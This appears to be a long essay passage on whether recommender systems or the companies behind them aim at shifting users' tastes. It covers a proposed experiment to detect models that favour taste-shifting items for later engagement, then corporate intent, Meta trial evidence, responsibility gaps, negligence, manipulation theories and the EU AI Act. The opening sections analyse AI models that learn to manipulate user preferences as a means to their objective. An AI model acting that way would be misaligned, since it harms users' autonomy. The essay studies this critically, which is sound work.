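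Even full knowledge of the recommenders' training horizons would show only whether shifting preferences could have been a means to a goal. To test whether it was one, researchers have to change how much the shift can improve the training objective, retrain the recommender, and check whether it behaves differently.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A platform could do this in three steps. The first is to find out which items shift tastes. The platform would randomly assign consenting users to see more or less of certain kinds of items for a month, then return everyone to the same feed for a while. Afterwards, all of them would choose from the same menu of items and say what they would like to see more of. The menu would describe each item clearly enough that users' choices don't depend on which items they had already come across. Harmless subjects, such as woodworking and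 cookery, would be enough. The platform should also follow up with users who leave, so that it doesn't mistake a change in who uses it for a change in users' tastes.

In the second step, the platform would train recommenders from the same starting point in four separate groups of users. The groups would differ in two ways:

- **Training labels.** Half the groups keep the platform's usual labels. In the other half, the labels count only the immediate reaction to each item.
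- **Selection.** Half the groups keep the platform's usual tests for choosing between models and settings. In the other half, the platform judges each candidate only by the first day's results among users whom that candidate has not served before, so that it can't benefit from having changed them.

Each group needs its own logs, model parameters and popularity counts. Luo and colleagues point out that their platform trained on pooled data, so the campaign may also have affected users outside it. Here, pooling would make the four groups more alike and could hide the result.

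The third step is to freeze the models and have each one choose between the same pairs of items. The items in each pair should attract the same immediate engagement, but only one should shift tastes. The platform then raises the predicted immediate engagement of the item that doesn't shift tastes until the model selects it. The increase needed measures how much immediate engagement the model would give up to show the item that shifts tastes.

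In the second version of the two-taste example, the myopic and long-horizon models both show the series, but they differ in how many clicks they would give up to show it. Suppose that, on the first of the ten days only, the platform also offers a film that doesn't affect tastes. The myopic model switches to the film once a broad-taste user is more than 60% likely to click it, while the long-horizon model switches only above 86%. The long-horizon model would therefore give up as much as 0.26 expected clicks that day to show the series, which is exactly what it gains from the change in taste. When the item that narrows tastes is also the most popular one, this test can reveal whether a model chooses it partly for its effect on tastes, which a log of ordinary recommendations can't show.

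| Where the price is clearly above zero | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| In no group | The process does not favour items for shifting tastes, so any shift is a by-product |
| Only in groups with the usual labels | Training has taught the models to favour these items for their later effects |
| Only in groups with the usual selection | The outer loop favours these items for their later effects |
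| Only in the group with both | Training and selection produce the preference together |
| In all four groups | The models favour something else about these items, or the pairs are badly matched |

If the models stop favouring taste-shifting items under short labels or first-day selection, that does not yet prove that the shift in taste was the means to engagement, because the items might also have brought people back by making them trust the service. The platform would then need another group, in which it uses the path-specific method of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt to remove from the labels and test results only the later engagement that came from changed tastes. If the models stop favouring the items there too, the shift was a means to engagement. If they favour the items as much as before, they did so for some other later effect. The platform can skip this difficult step if the models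 don't favour the items in any of the four original groups.

The platform should also measure how users' tastes change. If they shift just as much in groups where the process gives up nothing to favour taste-shifting items, the loop is drifting or popular items happen to change people. If the process gives up a lot to favour these items but tastes don't move, it favours them because of an effect they no longer have, or never had. The platform could also withdraw the items that shift tastes most, retrain, and check whether replacements with the same effect appear more often with the usual labels and selection than without them.

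Kuaishou has already run a small part of such an experiment. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* compares two training groups with the same reward and about the same amount of data. The model in the first group was trained only on videos that the older system had recommended. The model in the second was also trained on OneRec's own recommendations, including those from the test group. Compared with the previous version of OneRec, comments on the main app fell by 5% in the first group and rose by 6.4% in the second. This shows that the source of the data can matter a great deal, and that a platform can train competing models on different data while serving real users. It does not show whether users' tastes changed, because a model can learn more from the results of its own choices even if its users stay the same.

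The full experiment would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in tastes of 0.02 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect on attitudes in the X experiment, the platform would need menu choices from about 39,000 people in each group. It would also have to train several models per group, because two training runs can end differently by chance, and adding users can't make up for having only one run. The experiment would also have to last longer than the platform's usual tests. If a company judges its recommenders by how many users remain after a year, a month with no sign of a loss would be weak evidence.

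## The company: whether its choices make the shift its aim

People at the company decide what a recommender is rewarded for, how long its tests run and whether a winning model stays in service. Unlike an A/B test, they can also predict from the results how a feed will affect the next million users. If they choose a feed because it changes users' tastes, that change is an aim in a fairly ordinary sense. But people at a company want different things, so we first have to ask whose aim it would be.

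### Whether a company can have a goal that no employee holds

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that if we have to attribute goals to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has them. He thinks this applies to some organisations, because our best theories of them have to attribute goals to the organisation itself. Economists, for example, treat a firm as a single agent that maximises profit, and a firm may fit that model better than any human being does. On this view, "Meta wants more engagement" may describe a goal of the company itself, rather than being shorthand for what its executives or shareholders want. The argument doesn't apply to every group. Attributing a goal to the pedestrians on a street explains nothing, and when workers strike together, the goals are still the workers' own.

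List and Philip Pettit developed this account in *Group Agency* (2011). On their view, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. A company can meet these conditions with test reports, targets and a procedure for launching products. For Dennett, anything we can usefully interpret as an agent is one, but List treats successful interpretation only as evidence that the three conditions hold. On List's view, if nothing in a company's reports or plans concerns what users will want next month, the company has no belief about it and so can't be narrowing tastes in order to get clicks, even if that goal would predict its behaviour well.

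List and Pettit also prove that we can't always work out a group's view on an issue from its members' views on that issue. In extreme cases no member shares the group's view. Suppose a company's rule is to promote feeds that narrow tastes if doing so raises engagement, harms nobody and is legal. Three managers vote on each condition.

| | Raises engagement | Harms nobody | Is legal | Promote such feeds? |
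|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its rule |

All three managers oppose the policy, but the company adopts it. A direct vote would have defeated it, but the company would then have accepted every condition for the policy and refused the policy anyway. Once product teams start looking for feeds that narrow tastes, the company has a goal that its employees hold, if at all, only as an instruction. A defender of the shorthand view can answer that there are only people here, and a rule they agreed to follow. That is true, but no manager has a goal for which the company's goal could be shorthand. (The debate continues: Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on how individuals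 coordinate their intentions.)

The dispute probably matters less for real platforms than this example suggests. When a chief executive sets a target and the staff work towards it, the company has the goal on both views. The views could differ where one team picks the metric, another sets the length of the tests and a third proposes new feeds. But List's conditions usually fail in that case as well, because nobody has combined the teams' decisions in a form that the company acts on.

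List also suggests that we can regard companies as artificial intelligence running on social instead of electronic hardware. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since people make up a company but typically only design and operate an AI system. A platform company runs on both kinds of hardware. If software automatically launches whichever feed wins a test, the company may keep a feed because it narrows users' tastes, even though no one has noticed that effect and it appears in no report.

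### Four combinations of aim and knowledge

A company whose recommender shifts tastes could be in any of four positions. The tests in the table are about what the company would have done if its options had been different, much like the tests of a model's intentions.

| What the company wants and knows | Test |
|---|---|
| It wants changed tastes | It would turn down a feed that earned the same engagement and left tastes alone |
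| It wants engagement and knows that changed tastes deliver it | It would accept such a feed, but won't give up engagement to prevent a shift it knows about |
| It wants engagement and avoids finding out | It had reason to suspect a shift and could afford to check, but didn't check because the answer might be unwelcome |
| It could not have known | No study within its means at the time would have detected the shift |

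An owner who would lose money to make users hold certain political views is in the first position. The second is more complicated, because a company can know that changing tastes increases engagement without choosing a feed for that reason. In the first version of the two-taste example, the narrow series earns more than the varied feed only because it narrows tastes. A company that knows this and picks the series for its ten-day total is using the shift as a means. In the second version, the series earns more from the first day, so the company might have chosen it for that reason alone. To tell, one would have to see whether the company looked for another feed that narrows tastes after losing this one.

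The third position is the hardest to establish, because it depends on why a company didn't do something. Kuaishou can detect a change of 0.02% in retention, and a platform that measures retention this finely can't easily claim that a survey of users' tastes would cost too much, though it may not have thought of running one. A company that could have found out but never considered the question is careless rather than avoiding an answer, so it fits none of the four positions.

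Whether a company could have known that its recommender shifts preferences depends on the company's size. A start-up with 5,000 users, split into two groups, could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.08 standard deviations or more. It might run a recommender in good faith for years without being able to detect a shift that a large platform could detect in a month. Not knowing also becomes a weaker excuse over time. Since Russell's book appeared in 2019, any large platform has had a published reason to check.

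### Metrics, test lengths and the decision to keep a model

A company's choice of metric is weak evidence about its aims, because the same metric can serve several aims. Gamba and colleagues describe two explanations of why YouTube moved from clicks to watch time. One is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time was a better sign that people found a video worth watching. The other is that watch time and session length convert more directly into advertising. They point out that both can be true. Neither explanation requires that anyone at YouTube wanted to change what people like.

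Some metrics come closer. When Pinterest doubled the training weight of Pins outside a user's established interests, its engineers expected broader interests to bring people back. To the extent that those interests were new rather than newly discovered, Pinterest was in the second position. Few people would object, since the company was broadening tastes and its engineers said so publicly.

The length of a test affects what a company knows as well as which feed it picks. In the first version of the two-taste example, a one-day test shows only that the varied feed gets more clicks. In a ten-day test, daily clicks on the series climb from 0.40 to 0.83 while those on the varied feed stay at 0.50. The rise may mean that tastes have changed, or only that users are learning what is on offer, so someone should investigate it. Before this test, the company may have had no reason to suspect a change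 in tastes. If its analysts see the rise and choose not to look into it, the company is moving towards the third position.

The company could check for a shift with little extra work by extending the test by a day and showing everyone the varied feed. The users who had been seeing the series would click it at a rate of about 0.23, and the others at 0.50. About fifty people in each group would normally be enough to detect that difference. Real effects are much smaller and would take more people to detect, but a platform that is already running the test has done most of the work.

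A company can shorten its tests as a safeguard or to avoid learning how its recommendations affect people. In the first version, a one-day limit makes the company reject the series. In the second, the series wins on the first day, so the company stops there and launches it without seeing how it affects people. An outsider can therefore infer little about the company's motives from a short test without some record of why the company chose that length.

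If the company learns about the shift and keeps the feed, it can no longer be in the third or fourth position, wherever it started. How much this reveals about its aims depends on how much it would give up by switching. Replacing the series with the varied feed in the first version means losing 26% of clicks over ten days, and a company that refuses may just value clicks highly. Suppose its engineers then develop a feed that leaves tastes broad and earns only 1% less than the series. A company that still keeps the series cares very little about its users' tastes. If it turns down a feed that earns just as much, and we can rule out more ordinary explanations such as the cost of switching, we would start to suspect that it wants narrow tastes.

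### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Some people would skip these distinctions and judge a company by its results. They often quote the management consultant Stafford Beer, who held that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that a good observer infers the purpose from the system's actions and the resulting state. One of his examples was a car company that was slow to move spare parts between repair shops. The company might have been trying to tie up less capital in parts, but to Beer, who was waiting for his car, it was a system for not supplying them. He accepted that observers ascribe purposes to systems.

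Scott Alexander criticized the slogan in 2025 on the blog Astral Codex Ten. By its logic, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is to cure two-thirds of them, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide. But the hospital is trying to cure everyone, and the emissions are a side effect. Alexander also complained that people rarely apply the slogan to anything neutral, and instead pick the effect they like least and call it the real purpose.

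His best argument is about prediction and comes from a second post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the title abbreviates the slogan). If someone offered the hospital a cheap way to cure more patients, it would eventually adopt it, and if its cure rate were about to rise to 70%, nobody there would try to bring it back down to 66%. We can predict this behaviour by assuming that the hospital aims to cure as many patients as possible, but not by assuming that it aims to cure two-thirds of them. This is Dennett's test, and it also implies that a company whose recommender narrows tastes as a by-product does not aim to narrow them, because the company would happily take a more popular film that left tastes unchanged.

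Defenders of the slogan disagree about what it means. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's effects are precisely what it was designed to produce. In a reply to the online debate, nelhage (2025) separates two readings. On the first, engineers should study what a system does instead of what somebody intended it to do. Nelhage considers this close to a truism, but useful. On the second, a persistent harmful pattern is initial evidence that the designers or operators secretly intend it, which nelhage considers a reasonable rule of thumb that people overuse.

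For recommenders, the second reading also requires that the people in charge know about the effect and could change it. Otherwise, the effect's persistence doesn't help distinguish a hidden aim from an unnoticed side effect, because a retraining loop can keep narrowing tastes without anyone intending it.

One of Alexander's commenters, Rob, makes roughly this point. People who run a failing system often defend it by restating its purpose, and Rob replies that continuing with known outcomes amounts to accepting them as the real purpose. He compares this to a joke about a man whose outdoor cats keep getting eaten by coyotes and who keeps getting new ones from the shelter, so that he is in effect feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The joke shows that the man has accepted the outcome, but not that the outcome is his purpose. He still wants to have a cat, and he would be delighted if the coyotes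 stopped eating them.

Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, borrows a test from the doctrine of double effect and asks whether the system would switch if it could have the good result without the bad one. Alexander likes the test but doubts that it always has an answer. Suppose a charity's board and donors would be willing to help the poor without paying the chief executive a high salary, but the chief executive would not. It is then unclear what "the charity" would do. On List's account, a group can have a goal even if its members disagree, as long as we need that goal to explain what the group does. We would therefore ask what the charity's procedures would produce with those people in their present positions. Sometimes the outcome could go either way, and then the charity has no settled purpose on that point.

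Alexander also asks which system people mean. A housing bureau may make homes slightly cheaper while everything else in the country makes them more expensive, so it would be wrong to call high prices the bureau's purpose. People can easily make the same mistake about a platform, where one team may be trying to reduce late-night use while another is paid to increase it.

A single shift in users' preferences is not evidence that the company aimed for it. If the company learns of the shift and carries on, that is evidence that it accepts the shift, and the evidence is stronger the less it would have cost to stop. Showing that the company aims for the shift takes more, such as its refusal of an equally profitable alternative or a document in which it gives the shift as a reason for its choice. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten sensibly recommends looking at stated aims, incentives and outcomes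 together, but for most platforms, outsiders can see only some of the outcomes.

### Evidence from the trials of Meta

Two trials in 2026 made public an unusual amount of internal material about Instagram. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose most of these exhibits, and their cases were about addiction and child safety, not users' tastes.

The clearest evidence concerns the time users spend on Meta's apps. Emails from 2014 and 2015 show Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, setting targets to raise that time by double-digit percentages, according to Eastern Eye's *Zuckerberg denies targeting teens*. *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* (Block and Sulkin, 2026) reports that the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, once made teenagers' total time on the app a company goal. Zuckerberg testified that Meta had since dropped such goals and was not trying to maximise time. The lawyers then produced a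 2022 document with "milestones" under which average daily use would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026 (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026, *Takeaways*). Zuckerberg said the milestones were not goals but what the company expected to see if it did good work.

That distinction is real, since a forecast can be on a slide without anyone working towards it. It would be more convincing if the company had been willing to miss the forecast for its users' sake. In 2021 Instagram introduced "Take a Break", a reminder to stop scrolling. At one point 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document reported in NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that the team had asked to turn it on by default for younger teenagers. The company refused. "The tradeoff to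 core metrics was not desirable," he said, meaning the metrics for how long and how often people use Meta's products (ABC11's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) has the fullest account).

Mosseri says that the reminders helped less than he had hoped, that he wishes the company had fixed the problem sooner, and that this was one of many safety features. Instagram made the reminder the default for teenagers in late 2024, a year after the states sued. Volichenko left because he felt that the company didn't share his values, so he is not a neutral witness. But if his testimony is accurate, Meta knew that few teenagers used the feature, had an easy remedy, and rejected it to protect engagement. That is good evidence that Meta accepted long sessions at the time, but not evidence about preferences, because someone who scrolls for longer than they would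 like may still have the same preferences as before.

Another exhibit is relevant to whether a company avoids finding out. In July 2023 Instagram staff prepared a presentation for Mosseri which indicated that content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders had a teenage audience two and a half times larger than its adult one. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* describes messages shown at the trial, which indicate that a company lawyer told the staff to remove such figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information". Mosseri testified that he hadn't known about this and didn't encourage staff to hide anything. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said the instruction surprised him. He also said that he was allowed to give the figures orally, that reports linked in the presentation still contained them, and that the presentation led to Instagram's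 teen accounts.

This case doesn't quite fit the third position, because the company had already done the research. It instead raises the group-agency question of whether a company knows something that its designers know but its head doesn't. On List's conditions, the answer depends on whether the information can affect the company's decisions, and by Fogu's account it did. The figures measure exposure, so they can't be used to tell whether Instagram made teenagers more interested in such content or showed it to those already interested.

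Instagram's handling of age is a clearer example of a company not asking. A former engineering director told the jury that the company had a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (2026). Duffy and colleagues report that Instagram didn't ask new users for a date of birth until December 2019, though an internal document from 2015 included an estimate that more than four million users were under 13. A company can therefore know that many of its users are under 13 without knowing which ones. Zuckerberg said that Meta had weighed privacy concerns and that teenagers' ages are hard to verify.

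Two internal Meta documents bear more directly on users' preferences. One, quoted in WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Meta's apps. Another said that to win with teenagers, the company had to bring them in as "tweens". Someone at Meta may have hoped that early use would create a lasting attachment. But children who join early may also be the keenest to begin with, and becoming attached to an app is different from changing one's taste in what it recommends. Zuckerberg complained that the lawyer was mischaracterising his words, and estimated that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue.

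The other is about filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Experts whom Meta consulted said the filters contributed to body-image problems among girls, but Zuckerberg kept them available, calling a ban "paternalistic". A girl who comes to want a different face has undergone a serious change in preferences. By the standard above, keeping the filters after the experts' warning is evidence that Meta accepted that risk. But the experts' finding was about body image, not about what girls wanted to change. The filters are also not a recommender, and Zuckerberg says Meta chose not to recommend them.

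Meta denied the states' allegations and settled with them in August 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* reports that the agreement limits teenagers' time on the apps but leaves personalised recommendations largely in place, with a chronological feed as an option. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that it also requires an independent auditor with extensive access to the company's information. If the auditor told Meta that its feeds were changing what teenagers want, Meta would have to stop the change or knowingly accept it.

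## Responsibility when nobody aimed at the shift

If a recommender narrows the tastes of a million people, someone may be responsible even if neither the model, the process that trained it, nor the company had this as a goal. We hold a driver who looks at a phone and hits a cyclist responsible, even though the driver didn't aim to hit anyone.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Something is *causally* responsible for a result if it contributed to it. A frozen model can be causally responsible for a change in taste, just as a wet floor can be for a fall. *Moral* responsibility concerns whom it is fair to blame or ask for amends, and blame usually requires that the person could have known better and acted differently. *Legal* responsibility is whatever a court or regulator can impose.

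A party can have one of these without the others. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) mentions a British inquest in which the coroner found that a recommender had contributed to a teenager's death. This was a finding about causes, since English law doesn't let a coroner decide who is liable. A start-up with 5,000 users may cause a shift too small for it to detect. Blaming it would be unfair, though a strict enough law could still hold it liable. A company that knowingly narrows what its adult users like to watch may deserve blame without breaking any law.

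### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so its makers and operators can't fully foresee or control what it does.
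3. The machine isn't responsible either, because it is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
4. Nobody else is a candidate.

Some of the harm is therefore nobody's responsibility. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with a gap in responsibility that the traditional ways of assigning it could not close.

Few people would dispute the third premise for a recommender. The second is true of single recommendations, because no engineer can say which video a given user will see first tomorrow. But a shift in preferences is a change across many users, and a platform can measure how the tastes of 50,000 people have changed even if it can't predict any one of them. A deployed recommender also doesn't rewrite its own rules. People at the company decide how often to retrain it, which log to use, and whether to keep the result.

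The first premise is the weakest, because it doesn't distinguish between foreseeing a particular harm and foreseeing a kind of harm. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open can't predict whom the tiger will bite, but that doesn't excuse him. The tiger's unpredictability is a reason to have shut the cage. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that designers remain responsible for a system's safety even if we ascribe intent to it, and even as its behaviour becomes harder to predict.

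A smaller gap in responsibility remains when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm and every reasonable check would have missed it, because then nobody is to blame. But this isn't obviously a problem, since we don't think there is a gap in responsibility when an earthquake does damage that no one could have prevented.

A different difficulty is the *problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to software. In the first version of the two-taste example, a platform adopts the narrow series after an A/B test only if one employee proposes the feed, another lets the test run for at least four days, and a third decides to judge the test by clicks. Each choice is defensible, and each employee can truthfully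 say that their own choice would have done no harm without the other two.

This doesn't by itself excuse the three employees. If three people push a car off a cliff and no two of them could have moved it, all three are to blame. But those three know what they are doing together, and the employees may not. More of the blame belongs to whoever had the job of checking the combined result or, if nobody had that job, to the managers who failed to assign it. In most legal systems, an employer pays for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, so the injured person often doesn't have to work out which employee was at fault.

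### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

Courts have three ways to hold a company liable for a result it didn't aim at, and none of them requires the model to have a goal.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, in a case about a barge that broke loose, suggested that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

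where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Courts seldom do the sum, but we can do it for the second version of the two-taste example, in which even the myopic model narrows tastes. Suppose that losing a broad taste is as bad for a user as losing four clicks' worth of enjoyment, and that we can count everything in clicks. Replacing the series with the varied feed costs 2.66 clicks per user over ten days. It prevents an expected harm of 0.89 × 4 = 3.57. A company that knows these figures and keeps the series is therefore negligent.

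A company that doesn't know them may be negligent too. The one-day check for a change in taste, with fifty users in each group, would lose the company only about 32 clicks in total. Suppose the company has a million users and thinks there is only a 1% chance that the series narrows tastes like this. Checking and then acting on the result would still do about 9,000 clicks' worth of good on average.

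It is doubtful that losing a broad taste is as bad as losing four clicks, because nobody knows how to value a change in taste, and the person whose taste has changed may not see it as a loss. If it is only as bad as losing two clicks, the expected harm is 1.79, and the company may keep the series even though it knows what the series does.

Claimants must also show that the company owed them a duty of care, and usually that they suffered an injury the law recognises. *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court held that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health. Someone whose only complaint is that they now prefer a narrow series would probably have a weaker case.

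*Recklessness* means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. A company is reckless if its analysts suspect that the series is changing people's tastes and it launches the series without checking. This is worse than negligence, because the company had the risk in mind. The standard also covers many companies that avoid finding out, since a company usually has no reason to avoid the answer unless it already suspects something.

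Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. A zoo may have to pay for harm done by an escaped tiger even if the keeper locked the cage. Makers of defective products are often strictly liable too, on the theory that whoever profits from a risk and can best reduce it should bear its cost. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product is defective consider, among other things, its ability to keep learning after release. Rules like this can close much of Matthias's gap in compensation, but they don't settle who is to blame. The directive also covers only certain injuries, such as medically recognised psychological harm, and these don't include coming to like fewer kinds of video.

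Platforms also should not have to pay for every preference shift. A recommender that gives someone a lasting love of woodworking has shifted that person's preferences, and a platform that had to pay for all such changes would try to keep its users' preferences from changing.

### What share falls to users and creators

Companies accused of making their products addictive often point to the tools they give users. In the American cases, they cite parental controls and screen-time settings, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*. This argument could matter legally as well as morally, because many courts can reduce an award in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault.

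Adults who know what a feed is doing to them may bear some responsibility for the shift, because they can search for other things, unfollow accounts or use a chronological feed. But few people can guard against a change they haven't noticed, and in the two-taste example the user's taste narrows whether or not they click. The change can also remove the wish to resist it. Once a user's taste is narrow, they are happy with the narrow series, so their later clicks are poor evidence that they consented to the change.

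Sometimes only the creators aim at the shift. A political activist who posts on X usually wants to change readers' minds, whereas the recommender may show the posts only because people react to them. The activist is then responsible for trying to persuade people and for any lies told in doing so, and the platform is responsible for showing the posts to people who hadn't asked for them. One party's responsibility doesn't have to reduce the other's.

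Most creators make what the ranking rewards, without aiming to shift viewers' preferences. If narrow series earn more, more people will make them, and a creator who refuses will lose viewers to one who doesn't. This is again the problem of many hands, but the creators have no common employer. The platform sets the terms for all of them and can see the overall result, so it bears more responsibility than any single creator for what they do collectively.

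### Whether manipulation requires intent

Critics often accuse recommenders of manipulating people, which suggests something worse than carelessness. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation has to be intentional. They define it as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

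According to Carroll and colleagues, Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator must intend to achieve some aim but need not be aware of intending to manipulate, and may simply be reckless about the means. Someone who wants a lift to the airport and makes a friend feel guilty until the friend agrees may never think of this as manipulation. Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that manipulation is always careless, though only sometimes hidden. On his account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method shows that person a reason for it.

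Suppose a company runs the myopic model in the second version of the two-taste example to get clicks, and the change in taste is a by-product. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the company doesn't manipulate users into having narrower tastes, because it doesn't intend that change. It might still manipulate them into clicking, if it deliberately and covertly exploits their weaknesses to do so.

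Baron and Klenk also require an aim, but the aim of getting clicks is enough. On Baron's account, the company manipulates people into clicking if it knows that its feed may be bypassing their judgement and carries on regardless. On Klenk's, it does so if it doesn't care whether they have a reason to watch what it shows them. In both cases, the narrower taste is a further effect of the manipulation, much as a swindle may leave its victim distrusting strangers although the swindler wanted only the money. So none of these accounts implies that a by-product shift is manipulation in itself, but on Baron's and Klenk's, a company can't clear itself of manipulation by proving that it never wanted the shift.

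Klenk's account may classify too much as manipulation. A feed that ranks items only by predicted clicks ignores people's reasons by design, so it would count as manipulative even when it shows a carpenter excellent videos about joints. Klenk could reply that the company was careless and the carpenter was lucky. The company does seem careless, but many people would hesitate to say that the carpenter was manipulated.

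Krook sides with those who require intent, and adds that it may be impossible to prove that an AI system had criminal intent. A legislature that wants to cover unintended influence therefore has to say so.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU tried to do this in its AI Act. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans selling or using an AI system that meets all the conditions below. The wording is from the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*.

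| Condition | Wording | Does a by-product shift meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Disputed |
| Influence | "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group | It can, because an effect is enough |
| Decision | "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they take one "they would not have otherwise taken" | Hard to show when tastes change gradually |
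| Harm | "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" someone "significant harm" | Seldom, for tastes in entertainment |

The words "or the effect" were added late. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, and that the final text also covers systems that modify it without having that objective. But it also contains the word "purposefully", which seems to reintroduce intention.

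Lawyers disagree about whose purpose counts under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, and what that purpose must be. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) takes the Commission's guidelines to mean that the provider or deployer must intend to cause significant harm. This is hard to reconcile with recital 29 of the Act, which states that no such intention is necessary. DLA Piper (2025) concludes from a draft of the same guidelines that the ban doesn't require any human intent to deceive.

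Under the guidelines, purpose seems to be a property of the technique. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24* reports that a purposefully manipulative technique is one that is designed to influence people or "objectively" aims to do so. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a system can fall under the ban even if nobody at the company intended harm, unless the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. For a shift that is a by-product, this comes close to a negligence standard, because the exception protects only companies that took precautions.

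The purpose could also belong to the AI system. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed this for an earlier draft, using Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent. On this reading, the law would treat the myopic and long-horizon models differently in the second version of the two-taste example, although they show every user the same things. A regulator would have to find out how much immediate engagement each model would give up to change a user's taste. That would be difficult, and it would give companies a reason not to test their models. The guidelines' reading is easier to apply and fits better with the words "or the effect". But the guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the final interpretation rests with the Court of Justice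 of the EU.

A law about behaviour is also hard to apply to preference shifts. Franklin and colleagues warned that a system could change what people want now and affect their behaviour only much later, and so escape the ban. They proposed adding preferences to the text, but the final version mentions only behaviour. The guidelines narrow this gap slightly by extending the ban on subliminal techniques to those that influence how people form values and opinions.

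Even so, few recommenders are likely to break this law. The guidelines give the example of a music service that detects its listeners' moods and plays matching songs. They classify this as acceptable if the service avoids playing too much depressing music, because it then does no significant harm. A service that left its listeners liking only one genre would presumably be acceptable too.

### The Los Angeles verdict and the cases after it

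The main American cases are about addiction and damage to young people's mental health, not preference shifts. But they show what a jury has to find before it can hold a platform liable for harm that the company says it never wanted.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, Kaley. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jurors were not unanimous.

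The jurors had to decide whether the companies had been negligent in designing and running their platforms. Kaley's lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that the jurors had to disregard the content she saw. They had to find only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that the platforms were the sole cause. The jury could therefore find Meta liable even if it accepted the company's arguments that her home life was turbulent and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

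The failure-to-warn claim concerned what the companies knew. The jury found that they knew their platforms could harm minors and didn't give adequate warning.

For punitive damages, the jury also had to find "malice, oppression or fraud". California's Civil Code defines malice to include despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, as well as conduct meant to injure, so the jury didn't have to decide that anyone wanted to harm Kaley. The code also requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the company took part in the misconduct or knowingly approved it. Punitive damages, unlike ordinary compensation, therefore raise the problem of many hands again.

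KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) goes further, reporting that the jury thought the companies had deliberately built addictive apps. Some jurors may well have thought so, but a jury can find negligence, failure to warn and conscious disregard without deciding whether the companies aimed to addict users. KIOS also describes the verdict as treating the apps as defective products, which suggests strict liability, but the claims CBS News lists were about the companies' conduct.

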